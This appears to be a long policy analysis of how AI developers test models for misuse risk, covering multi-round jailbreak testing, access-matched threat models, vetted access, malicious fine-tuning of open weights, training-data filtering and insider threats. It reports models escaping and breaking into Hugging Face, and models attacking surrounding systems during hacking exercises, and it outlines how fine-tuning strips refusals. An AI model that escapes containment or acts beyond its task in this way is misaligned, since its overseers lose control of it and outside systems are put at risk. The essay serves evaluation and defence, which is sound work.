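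The results also support testing the product, because a test of the model's knowledge alone would have missed differences in resistance. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same level of knowledge, but Opus 4 scored 89.9 for resistance and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.2. Relative to the other models, Opus 4's knowledge was stronger in chemistry than in biology, but its resistance was much higher in biology (97, against 82 in chemistry).

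The combined score is less reliable. GPT-4o-mini graded the instructions on how complete and practical they looked and whether the materials were easy to get, but nobody checked whether the instructions would work. When three human experts graded a sample, GPT-4o-mini's scores were on average 18 points higher than theirs for usefulness and 24 points higher for resistance. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores only to rank models. A regulator could not use a figure from the table as a condition of release.

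Three of the Claude models returned blank replies in at least two-thirds of the conversation turns, probably because a provider's filter removed the text. Jin and colleagues count a blank as a refusal, which is fair for measuring what a user receives. But they didn't ask the open questions again after a blank, as a real attacker would. If those questions had eventually produced answers as useful as the others, Opus 4.8 would have a combined score of 77.2 instead of 63.9 and would look worse than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

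Jin and colleagues' threat model excludes tampering with a model's training data, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads), attacks on the tools it uses, images, long tasks that a model carries out on its own, and harm in the real world. Their attacker also can't fine-tune the model or run a private copy. Leaving out long autonomous tasks is probably the most serious gap for hacking, where models now do much of the work without a person guiding each step. A small cybersecurity pilot gave three older models tools, but it ran for only three rounds.

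### The lower-bound objection

Passing such a test shows only that these testers, with this budget, failed to get dangerous help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro first answered one scenario with a 20-character refusal, but by the fifth round it had supplied a complete laboratory protocol. It would have passed a one-round test, and a model that gives way in the tenth round may pass a five-round test. New jailbreaks also appear after release. Bowen and colleagues call the result a lower bound for this reason, and OpenAI's 2025 framework, as AI Lab Watch quotes it, treats any one-off attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

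AI Lab Watch's answer to that sentence is to add a safety buffer to the result. Product testers can do something similar by giving the imagined attacker more skill and time than a real one would have. Jin and colleagues do this to some extent, since their novice gets software that can escalate and prompts based on expert material. But such a buffer allows for more effort with known methods, and it is hard to see how anyone could size one for a jailbreak nobody has invented.

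Defenders of product testing reply that monitoring and repeated testing are part of the product. After release, a provider can catch some of what it missed earlier. In 2023 OpenAI planned to update its tests based on the misuse it observed, and to rerun them whenever effective compute more than doubled. xAI now promises a full assessment at least once a year. It may also run smaller ones after a serious incident or when it releases an updated model, and it may search public forums and known malicious software for signs of misuse.

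Narayanan and Kapoor give the best reason to think monitoring could work. A model has to judge each request as it arrives, while an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account and sometimes at the attack itself. The prospect of a ban or prosecution may also deter misuse. They admit, though, that there was little reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little about it. The blogger at AI Lab Watch, a critic of these companies, also expects people to notice small-scale misuse of a hosted model before large-scale misuse happens, and the provider can then withdraw the model.

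This reply is convincing for fraud, phishing and most hacking, where the harm comes in many small pieces and a provider can learn from the early ones. It is much weaker for a weapon that could kill thousands of people in one attack, because if a single success is unacceptable, detecting it afterwards is too late. The same blogger also doubts that a record of few past jailbreaks is good evidence about a sophisticated team that keeps jailbreaking a new model.

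Monitoring also requires someone to see the requests. Cohere bans abusive accounts where it can directly see how people use its models, but some customers run the models on their own machines, where Cohere can't see their data. Those customers have to do the monitoring themselves.

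## Testing at the access the named adversary would have

Testers can also start from the adversary in the threat model, which specifies a person or group and how they reach the model. The testers then work with the same access and similar skill, money and time. A student with a chatbot account calls for a different test from a government hacking unit using a security firm's login, even if both use the same model.

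The best reason to test at each adversary's level of access is that a model usually has several kinds of adversary at once. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between better filters, stricter checks on applicants and stronger protection for the weights. Separate tests help with that choice because each failure shows which route an adversary could use.

### How OpenAI matches tests to adversaries

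OpenAI adopted a version of this approach in section 3.1 of its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, tests should approximate everything "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract from the model OpenAI plans to release. Testers use the most capable settings and best scaffolding available at the time, on a version of the model that almost never refuses test questions for safety reasons. They also adjust their effort to the access OpenAI expects adversaries to have. OpenAI's only example is fine-tuning the model if it plans to publish the weights.

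The framework's biology thresholds are defined partly by who the adversary is. A model reaches High if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. One way to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

The cybersecurity thresholds describe what the model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, without specifying an adversary. If the model can carry out an attack from a one-line instruction, the attacker's own skill matters much less, and adversaries differ mostly in whether they can get access to the model and which requests it will carry out for them. So a cybersecurity threat model needs to describe access especially precisely.

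OpenAI deliberately gives its hypothetical novice better tools than most real novices will have, including the best scaffolding and a model that almost never refuses. It does this because it aims to test the high end of what it expects misusers to achieve.

The safeguards come back in a separate document, the Safeguards Report. Staff list the ways in which the planned release could lead to severe harm (thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), match safeguards to each, and assess how well those safeguards work. OpenAI gives three claims that such a report might make about malicious users:

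- Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help, even with jailbreaks.
- Usage monitoring: some users may get help, but the company will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- Trust-based access: the people who get the model will not use it to cause severe harm.

OpenAI therefore tests a model's abilities with refusals removed, much as Anthropic did under its 2025 rules, and considers the adversary's real access when it judges the safeguards.

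This may leave a gap for hosted models. OpenAI's example suggests that testers need to fine-tune only when the weights will be public. Someone who stole a hosted model's weights could fine-tune it too, and OpenAI deals with theft mainly through its security requirements. If fine-tuning would make the model much more capable, the score that sets those requirements may be too low.

The developer also chooses the adversary it tests against, and a weaker adversary makes the test easier to pass. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for releasing a model, but it may redact or summarise them to protect safety or intellectual property. A reader of a redacted report might learn that a model passed without learning how capable an attacker the testers assumed.

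### European and American guidance

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that do accept a similar principle. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, their testers should be at least as good at eliciting a model's capabilities as the misuse actors relevant to each risk scenario. The testers should also match the tools and scaffolding that the model is likely to have in use. Someone who can fine-tune a model can draw more out of it than someone who can only send prompts, so a company has to determine what access an actor would have before it can work out how to match them.

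AI 800-1, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft guidance on misuse risk, has a similar first step. Developers describe who might misuse a model and how, then use those descriptions to plan their tests. Neither text defines a standard novice or state group that every company must use, so two companies can both follow the guidance and test against quite different adversaries.

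In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document separate from its Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI. According to the document, the two frameworks together describe OpenAI's practices, but the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. An outsider who wants to know which adversaries OpenAI tested against may therefore have to check both.

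### What has come of OpenAI's rewrite

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI promises to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment, but gives neither the new text nor a date.

No replacement seems to have appeared by mid-November. At the end of September, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. In November OpenAI described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches customers.

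The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra officially reached that level on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced its release two days later, still citing the existing framework. The 2025 rule was to halt development of such a model until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did pause some of the work and then explain publicly what Astra's safeguards had to achieve, but it did so in a blog post about one model, using terms such as "robustly prevent" that leave a lot open to interpretation for the next model.

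The changes so far mostly concern what the model itself can reach, which is a different kind of access. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI put much of its effort into cutting training systems off from the internet and monitoring what models do on them. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated it.

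In a simulation based on the break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These results are little help in judging the risk from a human adversary, who might simply ask a model for the attack. None of the announced changes replaces section 3.1, so OpenAI's policy still appears to be to match tests to the adversary.

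### Vetted access as its own condition

A developer that gives selected users fewer safeguards is claiming that those users can be trusted. Of OpenAI's three claims, trust-based access is the only one that jailbreak testing can't support, because an approved user may not need a jailbreak. The developer instead needs evidence about how well it screens and monitors users, including whether someone could get approved with a fake company, and whether staff would notice if an approved user sold their login or an approved firm hired someone untrustworthy.

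Anthropic has to assume that some users of Fable, the public version of its model, are hostile. For Mythos, the version for approved users, it has to assume that users are who they say they are and will keep outsiders out of their accounts. These assumptions get harder to defend as the programme grows, because each new member adds employees, contractors and laptops that may be poorly protected.

Keeping outsiders away matters more because Anthropic says Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced adversaries. Such adversaries are also the most able to plant an employee in an approved organisation or break into its network. The version of Mythos that approved users get still has some safeguards, so these adversaries would probably get less help than the test result suggests, unless they stole the weights, in which case the distinction between Fable and Mythos would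 hardly matter.

OpenAI divided access to Astra more finely. It announced that a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first, followed by users of Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for security defenders. Everyone else gets a model trained to refuse more. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get a model that refuses a wider range of security requests, and OpenAI monitors more of their activity.

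| Who is using Astra | What OpenAI has to assume |
|---|---|
| Approved testers | The selection process kept out hostile users, and nobody else can use their accounts |
| Daybreak Blue users | The same, for a larger group doing defensive work |
| Ordinary customers | Some are hostile, and refusals, filters and monitoring will stop them |
| Accounts flagged as higher-risk | OpenAI can recognise suspicious users, and they won't simply open new accounts |

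The published scores need the same labels. In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of exercises in turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a newer set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that set and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI notes that these results reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default product, so they are good evidence of what a corrupt Daybreak Blue user could do. For someone with an ordinary account, the refusal rate in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests is more relevant. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in those tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

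OpenAI conceded that restricting access would also stop some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The vetted group has to be large enough to help defenders and small enough to check properly, and testing the model alone can't show what size that is.

### Writing an access statement

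An access statement should be specific enough that two teams who read it separately would set up roughly the same test. "A sophisticated actor" is too vague, and so is "a well-funded group", which one team might read as three people with $50,000 and another as thirty people with $5 million.

A useful statement gives the actor, the access, the safeguards in force, and the actor's skill, money and time. Both examples below are invented, and their figures show the level of detail.

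| | Novice | State group |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and aim | One person with a biology degree who wants to grow a known virus | A government hacking unit of 20 people that wants to get into a power company's control systems |
| Access | Ordinary paid accounts on a hosted model | The account of an employee at an approved security firm, used from the firm's own computers |
| Safeguards in force | Refusals, filters, monitoring and bans, with no identity check | Monitoring and a reduced set of refusals; the group is already past the identity and network checks |
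| Skill | Undergraduate laboratory courses; can copy published jailbreaks but not invent them | Professional attackers who write their own scaffolding |
| Money | $10,000, including replacement accounts | Several million dollars |
| Time | Six months, with new questions whenever an experiment fails | A year to get the account, then about three weeks before someone notices |

To match the novice, a developer could recruit biology graduates and give them the public product, a collection of published jailbreaks and a new account each time the provider bans one. They would work on a harmless organism for months. A one-day test with a list of questions would miss the follow-up questions, where a novice probably needs the most help.

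The test for the state group needs professional attackers, the version of the model that approved firms get, and a copy of the control systems on an isolated network. It should last three weeks. The provider's monitoring staff should work as usual without knowing that a test is under way, because how soon they notice is part of the result. A helpful-only model would be wrong for this test, since the real group would still face some refusals.

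The same unit might also try to steal the weights. Theft needs a separate statement, because the unit would then face no monitoring and no three-week limit. If one statement covered both routes, testers would be unsure whether they were allowed to fine-tune.

The entries also depend on each other. Someone with $10,000 can replace many ordinary accounts, and someone with several million may be able to buy or steal an approved one. A threat model that combines a large budget with an ordinary account needs a reason why the adversary wouldn't spend the money on better access.

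### Adversaries who change tier

The main objection to matching is that an adversary's access can change. The novice in the table starts with an ordinary account, but may soon have better access because someone else shared a bypass, sold a login or published a model. A test matched to the original access would then be out of date.

The total amount of dangerous help can rise sharply even if only a small share of ordinary users get as much help as approved ones. Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers have ordinary accounts and five have approved accounts, which give each user ten times as much dangerous help. If an ordinary account provides one unit of help, the ordinary users get 1,000 units and the approved users get 50, for a total of 1,050. If a shared jailbreak then gives 100 of the ordinary users as much help as the approved ones, the total rises to 1,950. A developer that tested both groups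 carefully but ignored movement between them would miss almost half of that total.

Shared bypasses are the easiest kind of movement to build into a test. A novice in biology can still use expert jailbreaks by copying the best published ones. The statement should therefore assume that every adversary has all public bypasses, and allow for new ones. OpenAI retests Astra against the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, searches for new ones with automated attackers and keeps a team on call to respond to fresh reports. These measures shorten the time a shared bypass works, but an attacker who needs only one could finish before the team responds.

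Bought accounts weaken any safeguard that depends on the account's history. Someone whose account OpenAI has flagged can buy an unflagged one and get the less restrictive model back. Approved accounts are harder to use this way, especially if requests must come from approved networks, as OpenAI requires by default for GPT-6 Cyber. Testers could measure the difficulty by trying, with permission, to buy or borrow an account and recording its price and how long it lasted. If the adversary can afford an approved login, the threat model should include that access.

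Adversaries who wait are the hardest to deal with, because a developer can't stop other companies from publishing weights. OpenAI seems to accept this in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage, and calls for them to find and fix weaknesses before offensive abilities become widely available. On this view, restricting Astra gives defenders time. This can be very valuable in cybersecurity, where a company that fixes a flaw in March is safe from someone who downloads a model in June that could have exploited it. Time helps less against a known virus, unless someone uses it to build up vaccine stocks or improve screening of laboratory orders.

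OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. A patient adversary might therefore benefit from both the rival's open model and looser limits on OpenAI's models.

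The objection rules out a statement that someone writes once and never revises, but it is weaker against matching itself, since a developer can add a review date to each statement and also test the next tier up. For the novice, the developer would repeat the test with a working universal jailbreak. If the result barely changes, movement between the tiers is not a serious worry. If it changes a great deal, the developer's case for release depends on keeping people in their tier, and the developer should look for evidence that it can. For an adversary with no deadline, the statement should list open weights as the access, even if the developer never plans to publish its own weights.

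## Worst-case testing for fine-tuning access and open weights

An adversary who can train a model further can wear away its refusals and also teach it skills it lacked when the developer tested it. Testing a helpful-only model shows what the model can do without refusals, but not what it could do after learning new skills. In a worst-case test, the testers remove the refusals and teach new skills, training the model to be as dangerous as they can make it within a stated budget, and then measure the result.

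### Fine-tuning through a provider

When a provider sells fine-tuning, it trains and runs the customer's copy of the model on its own computers, and the customer never receives the weights. The provider can therefore read the uploaded data, test the new copy before switching it on, filter its answers, limit the number of requests and shut it down.

Screening the training data is probably the weakest of these checks. Researchers have evaded such screening before, and even harmless data can weaken safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Some of the models had a safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. The safeguard soon stopped working, although the Wikipedia text had nothing to do with weapons. The researchers trained their own copies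 rather than using a company's service, but a screen for dangerous content would have let the same data through.

Testers should evaluate a fine-tuning service by using it as customers do, with the same screening, training options and spending limits. They should upload openly dangerous examples, dangerous examples disguised as ordinary work, and harmless data, then record which uploads the provider accepts, how often each fine-tuned model refuses, and whether it has become better at dangerous tasks. They also need to know whether the provider's filters still catch the model's dangerous answers and how long staff take to notice a problem. If the provider starts selling a more powerful kind of training, testers need to repeat the test.

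Filters matter more for fine-tuning access than in the ordinary product, where a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol refuses nearly all advanced hacking requests even without them. A fine-tuned copy may no longer refuse anything, which would leave filters and monitoring as the only safeguards.

### Training a private copy

Someone who has downloaded the weights, or stolen them, faces none of these checks, and the developer can't recall the file.

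The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning is necessary before developers publish weights, and that they should also plan for the whole range of modified versions other people might make. Besides fine-tuning a model, people can steer its internal activity while it runs, edit it directly, merge it with another model, or train a second model on its answers. Current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against this range of changes.

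A test for open weights should start with a version of the model that refuses almost nothing, then give it further training in the dangerous field, access to web search and other tools, and many attempts at each task. Testers should combine these, because an adversary can. They should also leave a safety margin for methods invented later, since the weights will still be available then.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

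In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Other developers had been estimating the harm from open-weight releases by how often the model refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that refusal rates describe only the released version, which an attacker can alter. Before the release, the researchers trained a near-final copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking.

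The imagined adversary is technically skilled, has good training software, can collect data from the dangerous field and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but it can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training run for the larger model at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, which this adversary could perhaps afford. It must mostly lack the expertise, the data and the money for the failed attempts that come before a successful run.

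The researchers first used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards some answers over others, to make the model comply with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general science questions stayed about the same.

For biology, the researchers also trained the model to search the web as it reasoned and gave it expert material. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they built extra training data for that. They note that a novice probably lacks the expertise to put some of this data together.

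For hacking, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player exploits a flaw in a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a terminal with security tools and could browse the web, except for blocked sites with published solutions. The researchers saved the professional-level challenges and five simulated networks for the final test.

They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. For biology, they also included three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used a helpful-only o3 in biology to represent what someone might get by jailbreaking it, and the ordinary o3 in hacking, where it refused only 0.7% of the time.

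| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss-120b after the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers on making a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts; the released model scored about 0% because it refused |
| Finding mistakes in published protocols | 54% for strong experts, 42% for the median expert | Below both |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on know-how | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below 80%, and about level with o3 |
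| Finding mistakes in experts' own unpublished protocols | 36.4%, a score that about one expert in five beat | Below 36.4%, and below o3 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Not measured | Three percentage points below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Not measured | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

In biology, the trained model beat o3 on one of the four main tests, the know-how questions, by one point. In the model card for the released version, o3 leads on that test too. SecureBio, working with OpenAI, ran four more sets of biology questions. The trained model did about as well as o3 on these on average, and it scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web search.

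Hacking performance barely improved. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals did not help. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach. Other methods, including picking the best of several proposed next steps, added at most four percentage points.

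Repeated attempts raised the success rate slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. A well-funded group could make that many attempts while looking for flaws in public code on its own computers, but an intruder who made that many against a live network would probably be detected.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues also thought that the release might increase the biological ability available in open models, but only slightly. Their comparison probably overstates this increase, because they did not give the other open models the same malicious training.

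The trained model mostly scores below o3, so it should also be below the High threshold if OpenAI was right that o3 was. The verdict depends a good deal on that earlier judgment. By the time of the release, OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the threshold cannot have been far away. The trained model's poor results on laboratory protocols are more reassuring because they don't depend on an earlier verdict.

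The outside reviewers METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. It declined to use best-of-N scaffolding on every test because it expected little gain. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small, that their tools were simple, and that they didn't try restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

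They also warn that several open models in a row, each only slightly better than the last, could reach the High threshold without any of them looking like a big step. A developer therefore has to check each model against that threshold as well as against competing models.

### Filtering the training data

Refusals and circuit breaking suppress knowledge that a model already has. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Everyone who downloads the weights then gets a model that lacks this knowledge.

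OpenAI tried a mild form of data filtering with gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut. After both models were trained not to refuse requests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as the researchers would have expected without the filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, filtered training data much more strictly and trained their own models from scratch to test the effect. Their software checked every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". A document with two or more of these words could then go to a small classifier to determine whether it concerned dangerous biology. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

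They trained models with different amounts of filtering. The strictest filter removed every document that the word list caught, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of a smaller final batch. A milder filter used the classifier to keep some of the documents caught in the final batch, and removed about 5% of that batch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, compared with about 117 billion for gpt-oss-120b.

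The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored the models on a version without the list of options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On general knowledge, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

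The researchers then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for about 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights) on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of related scientific text. The models largely resisted this, while earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The Wikipedia training that undid circuit breaking did not restore the knowledge either.

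The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous topics well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made them worse at using the passage, so the two safeguards worked well together. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the passage, and anyone with the weights can do both.

The researchers reply that someone who can find such a passage can read it without a model's help. That reply is reasonable for a single passage, but less so for someone with forty papers and no idea how they fit together. Open models have also become good at finding papers. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5 set a new standard for searching and browsing when it came out in January 2026.

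Filtering training data seems to work better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other researchers' experiments, in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works on precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not on tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to go along with harmful requests. It would probably also do little against hacking, because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming knowledge that nobody wants to remove.

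The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, and the adversary in OpenAI's study had enough computing power to run it thousands of times. Good training data is harder to get. The researchers' questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Filtering is therefore likely to be a serious obstacle for a lone amateur but a modest one for a well-funded laboratory.

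The result also comes from small, text-only models that had not been trained for conversation. A much larger model might work out more of the missing biology from what remained in its training data.

### Tests of the 2026 open-weight releases

When OpenAI published its study, some of its competitors had said very little about the risks of their open models. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had offered only a vague statement about weapons for Llama 3.1, Alibaba had reported basic tests of Qwen-2.5 with its safeguards on, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1.

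The Shanghai AI Laboratory independently tested 13 open models and 5 closed ones for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It could not rule out that most of the models had reached its early-warning level for biological and chemical risks, but none had reached that level for hacking. It tested the released versions, so the results are a starting point for estimating what an adversary could train the open models to do.

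Meta's card for *Muse Glimmer 30B*, an open-weight model from August 2026, still lists "standard alignment for refusal of harmful requests" under content safety. This matters for people who use the model as released, but it reveals little about a copy that someone has retrained as OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss.

Governments have tested several Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) dates the assessment to 23 July, which left Moonshot at most four days to act on the findings before the planned release of the weights.

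Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a network. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* cautions that one completed attempt does not show how reliably the model could attack real companies. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In 41 tasks involving Chrome's V8 engine, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the most capable comparison models did so in 20 of the tasks on average.

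The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not block any of the hacking tests. This is useful in a test of open weights, because refusals can't have hidden much of the model's hacking ability. The testers switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models, but those models may still have refused some requests. If they did, the real gap in ability between them and Kimi K3 is wider than the measured one.

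The test still falls short of the worst case in some ways. TechInformed notes that Kimi K3 underwent only some of the tests because of how it was hosted. An adversary with the weights could also train the model further for hacking, so its scores are best read as a minimum.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, before American testers at CAISI (2026) completed their assessment on 8 July. They found that the model was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. The model seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but CAISI notes in its fuller report that people who run it themselves can get around its safeguards.

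These results suggest that the hacking half of OpenAI's study is out of date. Wallace and colleagues attributed the small gain from extra training to the model's general weakness at long tasks. Open models have since become much better at those, so a developer can't assume that training a 2026 model on hacking challenges would add as little. CAISI (2026) judged another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be only about eight months behind the leading models in overall ability.

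### The case against worst-case tests

Critics can fairly say that hardly any real adversary resembles the one in OpenAI's study. A lone attacker with a biology degree probably lacks reinforcement-learning software, expert training data and a million-dollar budget, so a test that supplies all three may greatly overstate what that person could do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* supports part of this criticism by proposing that developers profile likely adversaries before a release to add information that capability tests leave out.

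A novice may be unable to remove an open model's refusals, but one skilled person can do it for everyone else. Wallace and colleagues note that many open models already have "uncensored" versions that anyone can download. Running a copy can also take little hardware, since the smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger one fits on a single high-end graphics chip. A test for novices should therefore assume that the refusals are gone.

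The criticism is stronger against the training in biology or hacking. A group that had built a good weapons model might well keep it to itself, so the novice would never get it. Developers can deal with this by reporting results for the released model, the version without refusals and the fully trained version, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. They don't need to settle how skilled the adversary is if even the fully trained version is well below the threshold, but the adversary's profile becomes important if that is the only version above it.

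The other complaint is that a closed model above the High threshold can still be sold with safeguards, while an equally capable open model may never qualify for release. This seems hard on open developers, especially since publishing weights lets outside researchers study a model and find its flaws, a benefit that worst-case testing doesn't measure.

Much of the difference is because only a hosted model can be fixed after release. The benefits of openness are a reason to accept some risk, but they don't change the size of the risk, and whoever approves the release has to weigh them against each other.

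The complaint is valid for closed models that customers can fine-tune or thieves might steal, because an adversary could add capabilities to those too. OpenAI has shown that companies can test closed models for this, since it also maliciously fine-tuned a copy of its closed o4-mini. The fair remedy would be to make such testing routine for closed models.

A worst-case test can also underestimate what a model can be made to do. O'Brien and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues both accept that stronger methods than theirs might get more out of a model. Somebody who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 can still work on it today, with better tools and newer models to write the training data. Developers could retest models they have already published whenever the methods improve substantially, and warn the people who would have to defend against any new abilities.

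## Employees, contractors and weight thieves as the adversary

Customers use an AI model with safeguards such as refusals, filters and account checks. Some of the people who build and test the model use versions without these safeguards, often before release. A threat model can have as its adversary one of these people or a thief who copies the weights.

### Who has access inside a developer

Developers need some unguarded models for their own work. Staff who run dangerous capability tests use helpful-only variants with the filters off. Researchers compare checkpoints (snapshots from training), and early ones may not have had refusal training.

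Many employees use a new model for everyday work before the public can. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, then lets employees use it with access to the internet and company systems. These systems include Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The model may still refuse employees' requests, as it would a customer's, but it can access systems that a customer's copy can't.

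Companies can begin using a model internally before outsiders have finished testing it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company reported that outsiders finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment. Another reported that outside tests for hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) were finished before broad internal deployment, but some other outside tests were not.

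Outside testers can become temporary insiders too. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models from within the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the work, the testers can get access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible.

| Who | What they can use | What they do with it |
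|---|---|---|
| Staff who test for dangerous abilities | Helpful-only variants with filters off | Measure what the model can do without safeguards |
| Researchers who train models | Checkpoints, training code and, for some, the weights | Build and compare models |
| Other employees | Unreleased models connected to company systems | Everyday work |
| Apollo Research | Selected unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and flagged behaviour | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers |
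| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Assess alignment and monitoring |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Find faults in training |
| Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests for trained models | Look for gaps in the tests |

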